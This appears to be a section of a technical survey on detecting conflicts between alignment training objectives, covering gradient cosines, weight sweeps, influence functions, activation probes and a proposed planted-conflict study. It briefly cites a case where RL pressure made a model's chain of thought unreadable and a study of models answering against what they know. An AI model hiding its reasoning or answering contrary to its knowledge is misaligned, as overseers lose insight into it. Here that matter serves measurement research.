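An aim that isn't part of any training loss has no gradient to compare with those of other objectives. For example, developers may want a model's written reasoning to stay readable without rewarding readability in training. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a coin-flip task in which a length penalty led a model to use abbreviations that no longer showed what it was reasoning about. Developers can measure this kind of harm by writing a test for the missing aim, but only if someone has thought of that aim.

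### Other ways to look for tension

The simplest improvement is to compute both objectives' gradients on the same prompts and compare them separately for each kind of prompt. In the refusal example, this recovers the cosine of −1 that is lost in the average. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a related property to choose which pairs of responses to label. When objectives disagree about which response in a pair is better, a model can't agree with all of them, so its errors on that pair tend to stay large. A selection rule based on expected gradients therefore finds such pairs without looking for conflict directly. Large errors alone aren't enough to identify conflict, because pairs that the model hasn't learned yet have them too.

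If both objectives have labels or scores for the same responses, one can also count how often they disagree, without computing gradients. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) took pairs of responses from a model before alignment training and checked how often two reward models ranked them the same way. The reward models systematically disagreed in dialogue. In summarisation, they agreed about half the time, as unrelated scores would. This measures how far the objectives differ, but not whether a trained model could use context to satisfy both.

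#### Sweeping the loss weights

Training with different weights on the two objectives shows how much improving one worsens the other. In the refusal example, p settles at w_A/(w_A + w_B). Raising A's share of the weight from ¼ to ¾ lowers A's loss from 1.39 to 0.29 and raises B's from 0.29 to 1.39. If the objectives were not in tension, neither loss would depend on the weights after enough training. After a short run, the losses could still vary with the weights because the model learns an objective more slowly when it has less weight.

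Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, ran such a sweep on language models with 7 billion parameters, pairing helpfulness with one other objective at a time. Before training, they measured the conflict rate (the share of response pairs where the two objectives' labels mark different responses as better) and the correlation between the two objectives' scores for the starting model's answers. The last column shows the number of weights at which the trained model beat the starting model on both objectives.

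| Second objective | Labels from | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.03 | 0.98 | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.07 | 0.91 | At every weight |
| Complexity | People | 0.20 | 0.10 | At two weights |
| Longer answers | People | 0.23 | −0.16 | At one weight |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.77 | 0.16 | Never |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.88 | Never |
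| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.85 | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | Never |

With human labels, a higher conflict rate went with fewer joint improvements. With labels from GPT-4, moderate conflict rates and high correlations went with no joint improvement. But the models trained on those labels wrote very long, repetitive answers, and suppressing the repetition raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the apparent conflict came at least partly from how the models generated text. They can't tell whether the answers improved or the reward model just scores repetitive text lower.

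They also trained each model only once. Improving on the starting model is a weaker result than a transfer gain, as the two-parameter example shows.

#### Retraining without one objective

Retraining without an objective directly measures how much that objective harms the others. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) treats this measurement as the true influence of a task. The method takes K + 1 training runs for K tasks, so two objectives need only three.

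Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. If B's weight rises slightly, A's loss changes at a rate of

−g_A·H⁻¹g_B

where H is the curvature matrix of the weighted joint loss. At a minimum where H is positive in every direction, this rate is positive whenever tension persists. It is also the slope of A's loss in a weight sweep. In the refusal example with equal weights, the rate is ½, so removing B should lower A's loss by ½, compared with the true 0.69. When B has three times A's weight, the estimate is 0.75 and the true value 1.39. The estimate gets worse as the objective to be removed gains influence.

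Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between influence-function estimates and retraining results in a small classifier, but they removed only single training examples. *Measuring Fine-Grained Relatedness in Multitask Learning via Data Attribution* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to separate tasks with shared parameters and reports close agreement with retraining on small datasets. Its derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Removing a whole alignment objective is also a much larger change than removing one example.

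When there are many tasks, the effect of removing several together may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit a nonlinear model to estimated results for many subsets of tasks. The correlation between its predictions and the results of retraining was 25% higher than for linear models and influence functions.

#### Testing internal features

Examining a model's activations might reveal tension even when both losses have vanished. One such test is to swap activations between reward models, as Tanwar and Atanasova did. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses a simpler test. It represents each objective by the average difference in final-layer activations between the preferred and rejected responses for that objective. It classifies two objectives as conflicting if the cosine between these averages is below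 −0.3, and as aligned if it is above 0.5. These averages can hide a rare conflict, just as an average gradient does.

*Rift* (2026) reports a more promising result from a deliberately created conflict. It compares GPT-2 models that give wrong answers despite knowing the facts with control models that give the same wrong answers without that knowledge. One test finds the top-ranked answer at each upper layer and counts how many distinct answers appear. In the smallest GPT-2, this count distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUC of 0.97. Models with the same outputs can therefore differ internally in a way that reveals a conflict. But this conflict was between knowledge and a trained answer, and a conflict between two training objectives might not produce the same internal difference.

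### Testing the measures on planted conflicts

To learn how often a measure misses persistent tension or falsely indicates it, researchers would need to deliberately create tensions of known size. No published study seems to have done this in a language model and then compared the measures.

*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* comes closest to testing this. It trains a small transformer in 63 configurations to answer questions about coloured 5 × 5 grids and to generate grids from descriptions, with every parameter shared. It looks for correlations and also suppresses the conflict by projecting one task's gradient. Full suppression changed the average accuracy of the two tasks by −0.002, well within the spread of 0.037 between random seeds. But there was hardly any conflict to remove, as its average magnitude was 0.005 on a scale where 1 means complete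 opposition. The two tasks also don't require different outputs for the same input, so there may have been no persisting tension to find.

The study's checks are still worth copying. One training method never learned to generate grids, yet its average cosine was 0.002, compared with 0.001 for ordinary training. The ratio of the gradients' lengths had a correlation of −0.65 with performance across all checkpoints but 0.02 among configurations that had mastered generation, so it detected failed runs rather than a trade-off. Repeated tests of the finished models showed that the accuracy scores were reliable enough to permit correlations of up to 0.99, so noisy scores can't explain the weak results.

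Other experiments have introduced conflict without knowing how much harm it would do. Mueller and colleagues added a task with shuffled labels, which made harm likely but didn't determine how large it would be. Hattler and colleagues built artificial gradients by mixing random noise with a common axis along which half the tasks point one way and half the other. This sets the strength of the conflict exactly and could test a noise correction, but it involves no trained model. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the second objective's reward model using either only response pairs on which the labels agreed or only pairs on which they conflicted. Training on the conflicting pairs brought helpfulness and instruction-following close to a trade-off. The two sets also differed in size and content, so conflict may not explain the whole difference in results.

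The refusal example offers a way to set the cost in advance. On the chosen prompts, let A always require a refusal and let B require one a share q of the time. With equal weights, the best joint solution is p = (1 + q)/2, which gives these values:

| q | Refusal probability | Gradients of A and B | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
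| 0.8 | 0.90 | −0.10 and 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine is −1 in the first three rows, although the harm to B varies by a factor of about 16. For the harm to be the same in a large network, each prompt would have to appear with both of B's answers in the right proportion. Otherwise the network could memorise which prompts to refuse under B.

A study could then proceed as follows:

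1. Start every run from the same language model and use identical prompts for A and B, so that the model can't tell the objectives apart by their format. Vary q and the share of disputed prompts, including some runs with no conflict.
2. Add the hard cases: a cue that shows which objective applies, rewards that rarely vary, an aim with no training loss, and a drift penalty.
3. Train on both objectives and on each alone, with the same amount of data per objective and several random seeds.
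4. Compute every measure at checkpoints chosen in advance. The people doing this shouldn't know which runs contain a conflict.
5. Compare the measures with the rise in held-out loss, both on average and on the disputed prompts.

The runs without conflict matter as much as the others. If a measure raised no false alarms in 60 such runs, one could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 5%. Testing whether a measure tracks how much harm a conflict does takes more runs, about 85 independent ones for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Any threshold for declaring a conflict should also be tested on kinds of prompts that were not used to set it.

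Repeating the study with larger models would help separate this tension from interference caused by limited capacity, because a larger model shouldn't change the costs in the table.
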